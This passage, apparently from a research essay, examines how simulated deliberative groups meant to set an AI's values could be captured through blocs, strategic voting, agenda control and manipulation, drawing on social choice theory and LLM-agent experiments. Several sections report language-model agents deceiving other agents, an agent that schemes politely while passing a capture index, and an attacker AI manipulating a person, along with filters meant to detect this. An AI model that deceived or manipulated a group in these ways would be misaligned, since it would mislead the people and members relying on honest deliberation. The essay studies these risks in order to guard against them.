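An agent based on the largest party's model drafted the agreement. In early tests, the researchers used a drafter without partisan training, and it favoured moderate parties even when given the parties' power indices. This suggests that people designing a simulated group should worry about who writes up its conclusions as well as who votes on them. The experiment cannot show how coalitions form, because the researchers chose the coalition in advance.

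### Do language models form blocs unprompted?

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) comes closest to testing this. It had language models write laws for difficult cases, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. Nobody told the agents to form alliances, but they earned 10 points if their proposal won and 5 if the vote was tied, and they could see how everyone had voted in earlier rounds.

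In groups of ten different models, alliances were loose. Agents changed their vote from one round to the next 72 percent of the time. When another agent had just voted for them, they returned the vote 16 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent if they had voted at random. In groups of five copies of the same model, agents returned the vote 45 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent at random. This could mean that copies cooperate more readily, but there were few runs.

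Some other contrasts between the two kinds of group are weaker than they look. Hota and Jokinen report that the network of votes was more than twice as dense among copies, at 0.25 against 0.11. Group size alone produces this difference, because five agents with one vote each can fill 5 of 20 possible links, while ten agents can fill 10 of 90. Copies of Llama 2 voted for themselves 87 percent of the time, but this is not necessarily a failure to cooperate. If all five agents vote for themselves, they earn 5 points each, while a win earns 10 points for one agent and nothing for the rest. Near-duplicate people in a simulated group would not be competing for points. They would care about the output itself and would mostly want the same one.

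Two other experiments made coalition formation part of the task. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents, running on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, sort themselves into teams to answer questions. In each round, they asked every agent whether it wanted to stay in its team or move. When they asked only for a preference, 42 percent of episodes reached an arrangement that no agent wanted to leave. A prompt that led the agents through the benefits and drawbacks of each team raised this to 73 percent.

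Guo and colleagues attribute much of the instability to inconsistent agents. One agent, for example, kept joining and leaving the same team. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. But in the division of 90 units, even consistent members may never settle. The teams in Guo and colleagues' experiment had no power over agents outside them, so the experiment doesn't show how a winning coalition treats the losers.

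Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, used a mediator to form coalitions among simulated agents, each with an ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming. The mediator repeatedly picked two coalitions and used a language model to write a compromise between their positions. In the basic version, agents joined the new coalition if they preferred the compromise to the status quo. The process stopped when one coalition had a majority. The best mediator needed about 5 proposals on average, while one that offered random sentences needed about 42.

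The agents never talked or looked for allies, so these were not spontaneous blocs either. The speed also disadvantages anyone left out. In an example with three agents, the mediator unites two of them in its first proposal, and the process ends before the third receives an offer. Briman and colleagues measured how close the final text came to the ideals of the winning coalition's members, but not how the others fared. They leave the problem of majority dominance to future work.

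### When a large bloc wants to harm one person

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that an AI serving many people could at least give each of them a private utopia, a world arranged to their liking. People could fill these worlds with newly created inhabitants but could not simulate anyone who already existed without that person's consent. Dai asked why the process that combines everyone's values would protect people in this way. If a big bloc wanted to simulate one person, X, in order to punish X, and only X and a few others objected, the process might forbid simulating existing people without their consent but make an exception for X.

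This case is hard because it can arise even when the discussion and the reporting are both flawless. Suppose eight of nine members would each gain 1 from punishing the ninth, who would lose 5. A majority vote favours punishment 8 to 1, and the sum of gains and losses favours it by 3, so a rule that weighs how strongly people feel does not necessarily help. With a million people in the bloc, the punished member could lose a very large amount and the sum might still favour punishment.

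People who didn't know which of them would be X might well refuse to endorse a rule that allows this. On that view, it is capture by a bloc, even though everyone is sincere. Kosoy's answer depends on a bargaining rule, which a later section examines along with lottery rules. Kosoy also worried about majorities, such as one that is disgusted by gay sex and wants it not to happen anywhere.

### How coalitions can help the outvoted

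The instability of majorities benefits the people they exclude. The four members with nothing could always tempt one of the five in the majority to switch sides, so nobody had to lose permanently. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that this is a reason to welcome majority cycles, because groups that expect to win some later vote have less reason to abandon the system.

A simulated group gets less of this benefit because it returns a single output. A coalition that happens to be ahead when the voting stops stays ahead for good, so it has a strong reason to end the deliberation early. The four members who lost all ten questions at the start are in an even worse position, because the five don't need their votes. They can bargain only if some further question divides the five.

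Trades can also leave everyone better off. In an example from Kosoy, Alice and Bob each have a private utopia containing something they don't much care about but the other finds very unpleasant. Both gain if they agree to remove these things. A rule against all bargaining between members would prevent trades like this as well as the harmful one between the trios.

Separate meetings of like-minded people can be useful for similar reasons. Sunstein (2000), quoted in the blog post *Deliberative Trouble* (2004), considered them a potential danger to social stability but also a safeguard against injustice. The two members who give animals the most weight might never develop their case properly if they could speak only in front of seven sceptics. They could work it out together first, then present it to the whole group to challenge.

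X might also be able to form a coalition for protection. In the group of nine, X needs four allies for a majority and could win them by offering each slightly more than the 1 unit they expect to gain from the punishment. X would give up just over 4 units to avoid losing 5, although the other four members could make a counteroffer. In a group of 1,001, X would need 500 allies and would have to give up more than 500 units to avoid the same loss.

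## How can a member profit from knowing how the votes will be counted?

A member who knows the aggregation rule can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their view, even without allies or persuading anyone. Most of what we know about this strategic voting comes from mathematical proofs, which show when misreporting helps. Experiments on people and language models give some idea of how often they misreport.

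### Exaggerating under an average

Suppose the nine members' honest weights for animal welfare are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. The mean and the median are both 50. If the four members above 50 all report 100, the mean rises to 61.1, which all four prefer to 50. The median stays at 50, because four reports are still above it and four below. If the four members below 50 respond by reporting 0, the mean returns to 50.

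Exaggeration cancels out here because the views are symmetric and both sides exaggerate as far as they can. If the lower four report honestly instead of responding, the result stays at 61.1. Some members also have more room to exaggerate than others. The member at 60 can add 40 points to their report but the member at 90 can add only 10, so a large moderate camp can gain a lot. Suppose five members want 60 and four want 0. Honest reports give a mean of 33. If everyone exaggerates, the five report 100, the four stay at 0 because they can't go lower, and the mean rises to 56.

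*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows where this process ends. It identifies the equilibria, which are sets of reports where no member could do better by changing only their own. If the members all want different numbers, then in every equilibrium at most one of them reports anything other than the highest or lowest number allowed. If one does, the output is exactly the number that member wants. In the evenly spread group, that member is the one who wants 50, and can report it truthfully.

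With equal weights and a scale from 0 to 100, the output therefore ends up roughly equal to the percentage of members who want a higher one. In the group of five and four, five of the nine members, or 56 percent, want more than 56. The output then depends on whether each member wants it higher or lower, and hardly at all on how much higher or lower.

Exaggerating takes little knowledge. The member at 90 can be almost sure that the output will be too low unless they exaggerate. The member at 60 has to be more careful. If the three above report 100, a report of 90 brings the mean to exactly 60 and a report of 100 overshoots. Li and colleagues point out that members who take turns revising their reports can reach an equilibrium just by seeing each other's latest numbers, without knowing what anyone really wants.

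Organizers sometimes try to protect an average by discarding the highest and lowest reports, as in figure skating. That would not help against four exaggerators, because the mean of the seven remaining reports would be 62.9, slightly worse than before.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The members might instead choose between complete drafts of a value specification by ranking them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that strategic voting is a problem for nearly every such rule. Their theorem applies when four conditions hold:

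- Each voter submits a ranking of the options and may hold and submit any ranking.
- The rule always picks a single winner and never uses chance.
- At least three options can win, each for some set of ballots.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose favourite among those options wins whatever the others submit.

For every rule that meets these conditions, there is at least one situation in which some voter gets a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

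The theorem doesn't establish how common such situations are or how hard they are to spot. In a Borda count, they can be easy to spot. With four drafts, each ballot gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. Suppose five members honestly rank the drafts A, B, C, D and the other four rank them B, A, C, D.

| Who misreports | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
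| Nobody | 23 | 22 | 9 | 0 | A |
| One supporter of B moves A to last place | 21 | 22 | 10 | 1 | B |
| All nine move their favourite's main rival to last place | 15 | 12 | 18 | 9 | C |

One false ballot defeats the draft that a majority ranked first. If everyone tries the same trick, C wins, even though all nine members prefer both A and B. To benefit, the lone supporter of B must know that A and B are the front-runners, that the gap between them is tiny, and that few others plan to do the same.

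A member who knows how the votes will be counted can gain more often than one who guesses. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 600 small elections, in half of which one particular voter could gain by misreporting its preferences. In the elections where that voter could gain, a random ballot helped about 13 percent of the time under Borda and about 30 percent of the time under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes until one is left.

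### Why a median resists lying

When a group takes the median on a single scale, its members have no reason to lie. In the evenly spread group, the member at 70 wants a median above 50. Reporting 100 changes nothing, because 70 is already above the median, and reporting 0 lowers the median to 40. No report by this member can raise it. Everyone else is in a similar position, so each member can report honestly without knowing anything about the others.

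This works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has one best point and likes an outcome less the further it is from that point in either direction. Li and colleagues cite a 1980 result by Hervé Moulin that, for such preferences, the only rules that make honesty safe are the median and variants that add some fixed extra votes before taking it. This doesn't contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, which lets voters hold any ranking. But not every moral view is single-peaked. If the member at 90 thinks animals count either almost fully or not at all, and that half measures are the worst outcome, they may prefer 40 to 50 and can get 40 by reporting 0.

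A realistic value specification would need many numbers, and the median then loses much of its protection against strategic voting. Suppose members must set one weight for animals and another for future people, so that each member's view is a point on a plane. One way to extend the median to this case is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the members' points. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) explains that moving a member's report directly away from the geometric median does not change the result, so a member gains nothing by simply exaggerating. But a member can change the result by reporting a point in a different direction.

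For example, suppose two members are at (20, 20) and (80, 20) and a third is at (80, 80). If all three report honestly, the geometric median is about (67, 33), which is 49.0 from the third member. If the third member reports (71, 80) instead, the median moves to about (63, 35), which is 48.3 from their true position. That gain is tiny and requires exact knowledge of the other reports. But *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) proves that a voter's gain can be large if their true view is in certain specific positions. It also warns of a vicious cycle in which voters respond to each other's tactics by reporting along the most polarized dimension and end up ignoring the others.

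A designer could take the median on each scale separately. A member who cares about each scale independently then can't gain by misreporting, but the combined result may suit nobody. If three members want (100, 0, 0), (0, 100, 0) and (0, 0, 100), the separate medians give (0, 0, 0). All three members are closer to (33, 33, 33), but they can reach it only by agreeing to misreport. With m scales, the total distance between the result and the members' views can be up to √m times the smallest possible total, according to a bound cited in the 2020 paper. This limit is about 1.4 times for two scales and 10 times for a hundred.

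Many members won't treat the scales as independent either. Someone who thinks animals should get less when future people get more has to predict the result on one scale before deciding what to report on the other.

### Summed scores, vetoes and agendas

A rule that adds up members' utilities is meant to count how strongly they feel, but members can't easily check whether the others are exaggerating. Suppose eight members each prefer draft A by 1 point and the ninth prefers B by 5. A should win by 8 to 5, but the ninth member can make B win by claiming to prefer it by 9. If there is no maximum score, this takes almost no knowledge, and the others can respond with even bigger numbers. If there is a maximum, strategic members will give full marks to some drafts and none to the rest, and once everyone does this, the scores no longer show how strongly members feel. Strategic members still need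 to know which drafts have a real chance, so that they can draw the line between the front-runners.

Under a unanimity rule, a member can gain by refusing to agree. Suppose the weight in the evenly spread group is 0 if the talks fail. The member at 10 would accept anything up to 20 but could claim that 12 is the limit. Everyone else prefers 12 to 0, so they will give in if they believe the claim. The hold-out has to know how much the others would concede to avoid failure. Holding out is also risky, because a second hold-out with an incompatible demand could leave everyone with 0.

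A member who sets the agenda may not need to lie. Suppose only the member at 90 can make a proposal, the group accepts or rejects it by majority vote, and the weight is 0 if they reject it. The proposer asks for 90. The member at 50 votes yes because 90 is 40 points away and 0 is 50 points away. The members at 60, 70 and 80 also vote yes, and with the proposer's own vote the proposal passes by five to four, although the median is 50. If rejection instead set the weight to 30, the member at 50 would reject any proposal of 70 or more, and if it set the weight to 50, the proposer could gain nothing.

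The proposer therefore has to know the fallback and how far the decisive voter will go to avoid it. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* describes an experiment from November 2026 with three representatives, one of whom sets the agenda. In one version, the researchers give the setter some of this information by telling it how many of the three constituencies would do better under a plan than under the fallback. A selfish setter needs to benefit only two constituencies under majority rule, but all three if the plan needs unanimous support. In the group of nine, a unanimity rule would likewise limit the proposer to about 20.

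### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

A group can vote on a conclusion directly, or vote on the reasons for it and accept whatever follows. The two methods can give opposite answers even if every member is honest and consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose all nine members agree that an AI should give weight to fish only if two claims are true: that fish can suffer, and that anything that can suffer deserves weight.

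| Members | Can fish suffer? | Does anything that can suffer deserve weight? | Should fish get weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three members | Yes | No | No |
| Three members | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 6 to 3 |

The group gives weight to fish if it votes on the reasons, but not if it votes on the conclusion. A member who knows roughly how the others' views combine can therefore settle the matter by recommending one method. Either recommendation can be respectably defended, because voting on the reasons makes the group's position coherent and voting on the conclusion respects what most members think.

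Voting on reasons also creates an incentive to lie. Suppose some members think that fish can suffer, but that suffering isn't enough to deserve weight. If two of them vote against the premise that fish can suffer, it fails five to four and they get the conclusion they want. They need to know which premise is easiest to defeat. Moral conclusions usually rest on several premises, so a group that deliberates for a long time would probably give members many chances to do this.

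### How the rule distorts the discussion

So far the members have misreported only when voting, but they may also mislead each other beforehand. Formal models of juries show why. In *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 2014, first published in 1998), each juror has private evidence and a conviction must be unanimous. A strategic juror reasons that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. Suppose there are twelve jurors, guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and each juror's evidence is right 70 percent of the time. If the other eleven vote honestly and all vote to convict, the odds of guilt are about 4,800 to 1 even if her own evidence points to innocence, so she votes to convict too. But the other jurors can reason the same way, and then their votes no longer reveal their evidence. As a result, more innocent defendants can be convicted under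 a unanimity rule, even though the rule is meant to protect them.

The obvious remedy is to let the jurors talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2014, first published in 2000) shows that a straw poll solves the problem if the jurors would all agree once they had seen all the evidence, but not if they are known to need different amounts of evidence.

*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) illustrates this with three jurors who each have one piece of evidence. Two will convict only if all three pieces point to guilt. The third will convict if at least one does. Suppose the third juror's evidence points to innocence. Under unanimity, her report changes the verdict only if both the others have evidence of guilt. In that case she wants a conviction, and she can get one by saying that her evidence points to guilt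 too. Lying carries no risk, because she can still vote to acquit if the others turn out to have evidence of innocence.

Majority rule can make her honest if she doesn't know how cautious the others are. If both other jurors have evidence of innocence and need as little evidence to convict as she does, her lie will lead them to convict someone she would have acquitted, and she can't stop them alone. Mathematically, when evidence is right 70 percent of the time, every juror has a reason to tell the truth if the chance that any other juror is cautious is between about 43 and 57 percent. When evidence is right 90 percent of the time, the range widens to about 26 to 74 percent.

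Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that unanimity is uniquely bad for sharing information. Under that rule, members will discuss honestly only if everyone knows that all the members always want the same thing. Their model also implies that members should not announce their biases before the discussion, which is a problem for a designer who values openness. If members can prove what evidence they have, however, unanimity may do better than the alternatives. Simulated people could prove many factual claims to each other, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove that they have a particular moral intuition.

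### Do people exploit the rule?

Laboratory experiments suggest that people vote strategically more readily than they lie in discussion. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made a jury-like choice. Under a unanimity rule, a large share of them voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The model of strategic voting explained these individual choices fairly well but predicted the groups' decisions less accurately.

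Discussion made much more difference in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011). Goeree and Yariv varied whether members had common or conflicting interests and whether the group decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different outcomes, as theory predicts. When members could talk, they mostly shared their private information truthfully, outcomes differed less between the rules, and groups decided better under all of them.

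These results are encouraging, but lying can be rare on average even when a few members lie skillfully. In *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, another laboratory experiment, the vast majority of participants consistently told the truth and tended to follow whatever most of the announced information suggested. A sophisticated minority consistently lied and then used the best decision rule for themselves. Such a committee could be easy to capture, since the honest majority believes what the liars announce. Laboratory participants also have little time to learn the game. Over a very long deliberation, more of the simulated members might become sophisticated, or members might learn to recognize the ones who already are.

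### Do language models exploit the rule?

Language models seem fairly honest in the tests so far, though few of those tests involve voting. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed their 600 elections to measure whether models vote honestly. In each test, a model receives the voting rule and everyone else's ballots, along with an instruction to vote sincerely, get the best result for itself, remember that honesty matters, or act as a voting expert. They have published the design and scores for simple baselines, such as random voting, but not scores for language models. They also describe work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant-runoff voting was comparatively hard.

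The nearest evidence on language models comes from matching markets, where participants rank the partners or places they want. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did under two comparable rules. But the models were not always more truthful under a rule that makes lying pointless than under one that sometimes rewards it, so they weren't simply working out when honesty was safe.

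A designer also can't assume that members will be honest just because the rule rewards honesty. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested models in an auction where bidding your true value is always the best policy. Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30 trials, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. The smaller model's bids ranged from 75 to 100 when the true value was 90. This looks more like confusion than cunning, since lying could not help it.

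In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models gave advice to a listener whose interests differed slightly from their own. Theory predicts that such advisers will be deliberately vague, but without guidance the models stated the true number plus their own bias, which a listener could easily subtract. The reasoning models could work out the vague strategy when told how many categories to use. But vagueness usually made the adviser worse off in this setting, so the experiment can't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

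Telling models to be strategic doesn't reliably make them deceptive either. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), such an instruction had no robust effect on how much agents hid or misrepresented, though the researchers could not tell whether the agents were unwilling to deceive or unable to do it well. Directly assigning an agent to deceive is much more effective. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) assigned one agent in a group to promote a false answer, and the share of the other agents' votes for that answer rose by 44 percentage points. Most of the damage came as soon as the agents began sharing what they knew. If simulated members are as trusting as these agents, a single deceptive member could be enough to sway the group's vote.

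### Would members chosen for good faith still misreport?

A designer could respond by choosing members known for their good faith. This would probably help, since most people in Goeree and Yariv's experiment were truthful even without being selected for it. A member who cares about the group's reasons for a decision, not just about winning, has less to gain from a false report.

But members acting in good faith still have an incentive to misreport. The juror in Austen-Smith and Feddersen's example lies to get the verdict she believes is right. A member who is convinced that animals deserve a weight of 90 and sees the group heading for 50 may feel the same pressure far more strongly. To that member, reporting honestly could look like sacrificing billions of animals to avoid telling a lie, with no later vote to correct the result. People with strong moral convictions may therefore be more tempted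 to misreport than people who don't much care.

Suspicion can also lead members to exaggerate. A member at 40 who would never cheat for an advantage might still report 0 because they believe the other side will report 100. If they are right, their exaggeration could restore the honest result, as it does in the evenly spread group. If they are wrong, the honest members on the other side lose out and have a reason to exaggerate next time.

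Designers could choose people who refuse to lie even for a cause they believe in. Such people might still disagree about what counts as a lie. Misreporting evidence clearly does, but someone could see ranking a rival last on a Borda ballot as an ordinary tactic, since everyone knows the rules. The members could agree beforehand to treat every ballot as a sincere statement, which would at least remove that excuse.

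Even then, the others would not counteract a single member who misreported, and the harm would depend on the voting rule. In the evenly spread group, a member at 60 who exaggerates alone can raise the mean by 4.4 points but cannot raise the median. In the Borda example, one false ballot changes which draft wins.

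## Which rules of discussion limit a dominant member?

Dominant members usually gain their advantage by speaking first, speaking most, being recognized, or seeing how others vote. Rules of discussion can remove each of these advantages. Most of the evidence on such rules comes from human groups, with some from language models, and little of it tests a rule against someone who is trying to take over.

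### Writing views down first

If all nine members write down a weight for animal welfare before anyone speaks, the first speakers can't start an information cascade, because everyone else's view is already on record.

Written views also give the designer a baseline to measure how far the discussion moved each person. Memory is a poor substitute. Researchers studied Citizens' Initiative Reviews, in which panels of Americans assess a ballot measure for other voters. They found that panelists who recorded their opinions in advance showed more change than those who recalled them afterwards, partly because people tended to remember having been undecided.

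The organizers mostly avoided asking in advance because they didn't want to encourage panelists to form an opinion before hearing the evidence. This is the rule's main drawback, since someone who has written down 10 may keep defending it out of pride.

### Delphi rounds

In the Delphi method, panelists make private judgments over several rounds. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes how anonymous panelists each give an answer, and a facilitator sends everyone a summary, sometimes with reasons. The panelists then answer again. When the answers stop changing much, the facilitator combines them, usually with equal weights. The method is a response to research in which groups followed their most dogmatic or dominant members instead of their most knowledgeable ones.

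A stubborn member can still gain influence through the facilitator's summary. Suppose eight members start at 20 and one stays at 100. The average is 29. If the facilitator reports the average each round and the eight move halfway towards it, they will be at about 33 after three rounds and will eventually approach 100. If the facilitator reports the median instead, nobody moves, because the median is 20.

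Bolger and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 252 people answered ten yes-or-no forecasting questions. Each participant then read between 6 and 18 answers, with reasons, that other people had given earlier. Two-thirds of these answers always contradicted the participant's own. Participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and the changes did not make their forecasts more accurate overall.

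People who answer privately may therefore resist a majority quite well, but they may also resist good reasons. Bolger and colleagues point out that real Delphi panels usually change their answers much more, and that a yes-or-no question leaves no room to move partway. They also found that people who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often. This is a problem for any method that relies on voluntary revision, because the most dogmatic members will keep most of their opening view when the final answers are averaged.

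### Turns, names and ballots

The case for rules about turns, names and ballots rests more on how they work than on experiments that isolate them.

Equal turns stop a member from gaining influence by talking more than the others, and a random speaking order stops anyone from choosing to go first. A bloc of three that can choose when to speak will always take the first two places, which can be enough to start a cascade. In a random order of nine members, it gets both places only one time in twelve. The drawback of equal turns is that members don't all have the same amount to say. Someone whose experience nobody else shares may need more than a ninth of the time to explain it.

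Anonymous contributions are meant to reduce the effect of status. They don't remove differences in skill, which still mattered when Ko and colleagues hid which model had written what. People who have talked for centuries would recognize each other's style, unless software reworded every message. Anonymity also allows one member to pose as several, so the system has to limit how often each person contributes. And a member who keeps exaggerating never gets a bad reputation.

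A secret ballot lets a member who has given up arguing still vote as they think. It also makes vote trades harder to enforce, because members can't check who kept the bargain, but this discourages useful trades as well as harmful ones. Secrecy hides strategic votes too. It offers little protection under a unanimity rule, since the others learn from a single "no" that they need to find the dissenter, and it can't help a member who has already been manipulated into sincere agreement.

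### Small groups with changing membership

If nine members split into three groups of three, a dominant member can address only two others at a time. Reshuffling the groups regularly spreads good arguments but lets a stubborn member reach everyone eventually. Fixed groups limit that member's reach better, though a group that happens to be like-minded may become more extreme.

The designer then has to combine the groups' conclusions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which 1,000 residents would talk at 100 tables of ten. An AI mediator would look for agreement first among the ten tables in each cluster, then among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at each level.

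Merging in stages can give a well-placed minority too much power. If every stage of the scheme for 1,000 residents used majority rule, a bloc could win with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people (22 percent). In the group of nine, four members could beat the other five by holding two seats in each of two subgroups. Random seating would produce this arrangement about 21 percent of the time. The 1,000-resident scheme is designed to find widely acceptable statements instead of bare majorities, which should make such a takeover harder.

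### A duty to state the opposing case

A member who shares only selected true facts can mislead the group without breaking any of the rules described so far. One remedy is to make members present the best case against their own view before they argue for it. The panels in Citizens' Initiative Reviews do something similar as a group, writing arguments for and against a ballot measure whatever their members think of it.

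Somebody has to decide whether a member has stated the other side fairly. If the opponents decide, a stubborn opponent can block the discussion by rejecting every attempt. If a neutral judge decides, a fluent member may describe the opposing case just well enough to pass while leaving out its best argument.

### Facilitators and shared norms

A trained facilitator can do things that a fixed rule can't, such as noticing that a quiet member has been trying to speak. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 forums, but facilitators oversaw all of them, so the results can't show what would have happened without facilitators. The results do suggest that preparing the participants matters a great deal.

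The researchers used the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants sort statements about an issue by how much they agree with them, and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers compare their agreement on the statements with their agreement on the policies. The index is high when the two levels of agreement match, so people who disagree can still score well if their reasons explain the disagreement.

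The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. Group building made the largest difference of any forum feature. It ranged from brief introductions to having participants work out their own rules of discussion. Taking part in a forum at all was associated with a rise of about 0.11, and each of the five levels of group building with about 0.08. In a Swedish study, the index rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in a group that was briefed on norms, and from 0.43 to 0.67 in one that wrote its own rules and had mindfulness training. It fell from 0.40 to 0.28 among people who didn't deliberate.

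Reasoning tended to be worse when a forum combined a complex issue with direct influence on policy, perhaps because people began to act strategically. In one forum on climate change, firm sceptics behaved strategically when decision-makers attended, then left once they realized their views would not prevail, after which the index improved. A simulated group that decides an AI's values would face a very complex issue with very high stakes, so it may need the most group building.

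Niemeyer and colleagues argue that domination would lower the index, but they didn't measure domination. A member who converted everyone to the same reasons and the same policy would raise the index to its maximum, so a group with a high score may still have been taken over by one member.

Participants' own opinions of a forum can't rule out domination, because participants can't take into account what a quiet member never told them. Across fifteen Citizens' Initiative Reviews between 2010 and 2018, researchers surveyed 318 panelists, who met for four or five days with facilitators, advocates and experts. The panelists rated the openness and respect of their discussions at 4.4 out of 5 on average. Those who gave higher ratings were more satisfied and felt they had learned more, but they didn't change their opinions more. Panelists who met for five days reported more change than those who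 met for four, but the five-day panels were also the earliest, so other differences may explain this.

Language models can also facilitate, but this can cause other problems. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) limited the model to managing the process and barred it from recommending a decision. Its messages were much longer than those of human facilitators and kept arriving throughout a ten-minute discussion. Participants' feedback also suggested that being called on in front of the group could be uncomfortable.

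### The Habermas Machine

Members don't have to speak to each other at all if a machine mediates between them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built such a system, the Habermas Machine, from two language models. They studied it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. Discussing one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes:

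1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. The other model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule uses these predictions to choose which drafts to show, and prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
4. The members rank the chosen drafts themselves, then privately criticize the winner.
5. The machine writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the members rank those.

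This removes interruptions and unequal speaking time. In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants who had received some training and could earn a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine beats professional mediators. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 points on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 100 (unanimity). Agreement didn't rise in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions.

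The machine represented minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and the machine gave their opinions 29 percent of the weight in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. But members' views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Majorities grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and minorities in 20 to 26 percent.

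Minorities seem to have gained the extra weight by criticizing the first draft, so a committed minority might learn to object to every draft. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine relies on people being sincere and that people may learn to manipulate it with practice. They also warn that the model that predicts rankings may get them wrong for people who struggle to express themselves. A skilled writer could then keep an advantage even though nobody hears them speak.

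*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes two further criticisms. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because he did not think people should steer a discussion towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's training data, target and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation, which is hard to do if the members never meet.

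Palomo Hernández's point is the most serious for a value specification, because indirect normativity is meant to spare designers such choices. There is also a practical difficulty, since a statement that animals deserve consideration might please both the member at 10 and the member at 90 without giving the AI a number.

### A charter and a mediator

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) tested mediation on a simulated society of 17 language-model agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The agents had traumatic memories and hidden agendas, and over ten sessions they faced a budget crisis and a water shortage.

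The researchers created a Power-Preservation Index. To calculate it, a program scans what the agents say and write for self-serving or anti-democratic language, such as proposals to ban an opposing party from a debate, and adds more to the score for more severe language. The strong charter in the table is a set of principles, such as prioritizing public welfare and ensuring that minorities can take part, that the researchers put into the instructions of the legislators and the prime minister.

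| Rules | Power-Preservation Index | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 |
| Strong charter, free debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| Strong charter, mediated debate | 0.45 | 9 |

The charter halved the index, and adding the mediator halved it again. Srinivasan and Patapati don't report results for a mediator without the strong charter, so we can't tell whether mediation would work alone. They ran each version only a few times. The index is also a weak test of capture, because agents told to put the public first would naturally sound less selfish, and an agent that schemed politely would score well.

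### Can software recognize manipulation?

Software could also screen each message before anyone reads it, then block it, add a warning or restate it neutrally. Christiano and Dai have debated whether this could work. Dai imagined an attacker who tells an AI to talk with Christiano, perhaps for years, until he adopts a particular moral theory. Each message would look like ordinary conversation, so it is unclear what a filter could flag.

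Christiano answered that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If the attacker's AI can predict that a message will push him towards an error, an equally capable defender can predict it too. The defender would look at a message's likely effect instead of judging whether the speaker was malicious.

A manipulator would be easier to detect from several messages than from one. Suppose the persuasiveness of ordinary messages follows a bell curve, and a manipulator always sends the most persuasive of ten drafts, which is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average. About 7 percent of ordinary messages are at least that persuasive, so one such message doesn't prove manipulation. But four ordinary messages in a row would average that high only about once in 700 times.

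An honest member who has a very good case might produce the same pattern. Christiano accepted that a defender who sees only the sent messages may be unable to tell a skewed selection from an argument that really does favour one side. He thought this could happen only when the answer depends on something that other people know and the listener and their AI do not. The designer of a simulation may be able to help by recording the drafts that members discard, but not the messages they reject before writing them down.

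Dai's deeper worry was that a person and their AI may both be unable to detect philosophical errors unless they know which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to philosophical truth. Dai also considered a filter that flags anything an uncorrupted person would be unlikely to say. Such a filter would penalize people for changing their minds in unexpected ways, so moral progress would depend on what the filter's model predicted. Christiano preferred to put off moral deliberation until a safer time, but a simulated group can't do that because it exists to deliberate.

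### When the mediator dominates

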